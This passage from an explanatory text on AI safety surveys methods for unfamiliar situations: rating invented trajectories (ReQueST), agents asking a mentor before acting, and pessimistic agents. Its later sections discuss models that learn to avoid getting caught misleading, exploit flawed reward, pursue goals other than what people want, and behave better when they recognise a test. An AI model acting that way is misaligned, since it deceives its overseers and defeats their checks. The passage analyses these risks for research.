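The system uses four versions of $J$. The first selects trajectories on which the ensemble disagrees, as in the choice of response pairs for raters. The second selects trajectories with high predicted reward, which exposes behaviour that the reward model overrates. The third selects those with low predicted reward, which adds examples of danger, and the fourth selects novel ones.

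In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a map without falling into a trap. It trained in the corner furthest from the trap and was then tested starting close to it. The reward model trained on invented steps recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. Two other methods, which used feedback only on places the agent had visited, identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

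The map was an easy case for ReQueST because Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules of movement by hand and let each invented step jump to any point. The "users" in all the experiments were programs that knew the true reward. When the agent started its test from the same point as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes did worse. In a car-racing game it worked best with realistic trajectories, which suggests that in complicated environments its invented trajectories must stay close to realistic ones. The random exploration in step 1 may also enter unsafe states, although developers could instead use records of experts behaving safely.

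Answers from real people are less certain. Someone who only reads about a situation may overlook what would matter most to them in it, and the bean experiments suggest that people lean towards judging new cases "bad".

### Asking for help before acting

An agent can also learn from a mentor by asking what to do before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define the payoff in each round as the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round is the product of these payoffs, so a low average error rate isn't enough. An agent that is 99.999% safe in each round has only a 0.005% chance of getting through a million rounds without a catastrophe.

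The agent can ask less often only if an answer in one situation helps in others. Let $\mu(x, a)$ be the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m(x)$ be what the mentor would do there. The key assumption, called local generalisation, is

$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

If two situations are similar, the mentor's choice in one is almost as safe in the other. But Plaut and colleagues prove that this is not enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their example divides the situations into many small regions, and an answer in one region gives no information about the next.

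They get a positive result by adding the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have matched the mentor's answers. In each round it picks one and follows it, unless it asks the mentor instead. It asks in some rounds at random, much like an auditor who samples unflagged transcripts, and whenever it has not seen the mentor choose the proposed action in a similar enough situation. As the number of rounds $T$ grows, both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which the agent asks go to zero.

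The share may fall very slowly. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The table shows this bound for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers that describe a situation | Questions in a million rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 373,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 |

These are upper bounds, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) presents a practical method that learns to recognise states from which a robot can't recover and requests an intervention when the robot is in one. The method still needs labels for thousands of states.

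The agent in the 2024 paper never observes the payoffs, so it learns what the mentor does without learning what the mentor values. The advantage is that feedback no longer depends on what the agent has tried, but the agent can't detect the mentor's mistakes. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee from safety to reward. When some actions are irreversible and the agent never gets a fresh start, its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks the mentor less and less often. If the mentor avoids a harmless and useful action because of an old bad experience, the guarantee allows the agent to avoid it too.

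### Assuming the worst about the unknown

A pessimistic agent considers every value function or world model that still fits the evidence and judges each action by its lowest value under any of them. In the errand example, using a false name is worth 1 or −4, so the pessimist counts it as −4 and leaves the errand undone. An optimistic learner would count it as 1 and try it. Such optimism is reasonable when choosing a chatbot's phrasing, but not when an action could be fatal.

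Cohen and Hutter, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events with a probability as close to one as its designer likes. The result covers bad events that nobody has thought to define. The agent does at least as well as a mentor, so its caution doesn't make it useless. But the first successful use of a new medicine is also an unprecedented event, and pessimism alone gives the agent no reason to treat it differently. The agent is also only theoretical, because the computation is feasible only for very simple sets of world models.

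The comparison with the mentor also has a weakness. According to Plaut and colleagues, reward guarantees in this line of work compare the agent with the mentor only from the states the agent has reached. An agent that had already entered "Hell" would satisfy such a guarantee, since nobody could do better from there.

| Remedy | Main assumptions | Main cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
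| Rating invented situations | A good model of the environment, and people who can judge a case they have not lived through | Building the model and collecting the ratings | Cases that the model cannot produce or that people misjudge |
| Asking before acting | A competent mentor who is available in time, and similar situations that call for similar actions | Many questions when situations are complicated | The mentor's own errors and mistaken fears |
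| Assuming the worst | A set of hypotheses that includes the truth, and a mentor who sets precedents | Lost opportunities and infeasible computation | Good options that nobody has shown to be safe |

For most developers, rating invented situations is the easiest of these to try, since language models can write descriptions of unusual cases cheaply. Asking the mentor before acting is better for actions that can't be undone, if the mentor can see enough to give a sound answer.

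### Does broad knowledge of human values fill the gaps?

The errand assistant learned about people only from their ratings. A language model is also trained on a vast amount of text about honesty, privacy and fairness, so it might correctly predict how users feel about false names before anyone tells it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* discusses an optimistic argument that human values may be a simpler concept for a model to learn than the details of how people produce ratings. Training that favours simple explanations would then find the right values first.

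The essay argues for scepticism by comparing "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require a model to understand other people's beliefs, so the first isn't obviously simpler. The second fits the feedback better, because people object only to deception they notice.

Suppose a model, based on its general knowledge, assigns a thousand times as much probability to users wanting real success as to their wanting the appearance of success. Feedback on cases where the two coincide leaves this ratio unchanged, so the model still correctly favours real success. But suppose it also gets comparisons in which a hidden failure fools the rater, where the failed result is worse than the alternative by 1 but looks better by 1. If raters choose by appearances, then under the Bradley–Terry model each comparison has a 73% chance of multiplying the odds in favour of "appearance"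 by 2.7, and otherwise divides them by 2.7. On average, about 15 such comparisons cancel the thousand-to-one advantage. Broad knowledge can therefore help a great deal when feedback is missing, but it protects only weakly against wrong feedback.

Unfamiliar situations raise a separate difficulty, which the essay calls concept extrapolation. A concept such as "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations that usually go together, but in a radically new situation some may be present without the others. People hardly notice this problem because asking "is this flourishing?" is close to asking "is this good?", and they answer by consulting their own reactions. An AI system without such reactions would have only the associations to go by and might extend the concept in ways that people find plainly wrong.

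A commenter on the essay disagrees, arguing that models such as Claude Opus can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar scenarios, using moral intuitions picked up from text and later training. The commenter also argues that human reactions are a less reliable guide to new cases than the essay suggests, because people learn much of their morality from their culture, and innate compassion did not stop most people in history from accepting slavery that they saw every day. The essay anticipates part of this objection, arguing that good answers about strange science-fiction scenarios are weak evidence because the internet is full of such stories and people's reactions to them.

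Good answers also show only that a model understands what people want, and a model that understands this perfectly could still pursue something else. To test for this, a developer could train a model on cases where two value functions agree and hold out a whole class of cases where they differ. The model would then have to predict what people would say about the held-out cases, and also act in them without any sign that someone is watching. If it predicts well but acts on the wrong value function, it understands what people want but is not motivated to pursue it. The developer would have to choose cases that are rare in the training text, and a model that recognised the test might still behave better than usual.

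Further training could in principle supply the motive. As a model improves, raters move on to subtler faults, so once it has stopped lying outright, they may start correcting misleading omissions. But they can correct a fault only if it comes up and they notice it. According to the essay, continued training on a flawed reward also pushes a system towards exploiting the flaws, while stopping early leaves it with whatever values it has at that point. The essay is about a hypothetical AI system with a brain-like design, but the same dilemma arises when raters judge from incomplete logs.

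The essay suggests, without claiming to have a solution, that people may partly avoid the dilemma by updating selectively. On its account, they adjust their sense of compassion only when other people are physically present, so a harm they never witness doesn't teach them that such harms are acceptable. A developer could try something similar by training a model's values only on cases where the evaluators saw the full record. The model would then learn nothing false from hidden failures, though cases that can be fully recorded may differ from the rest.
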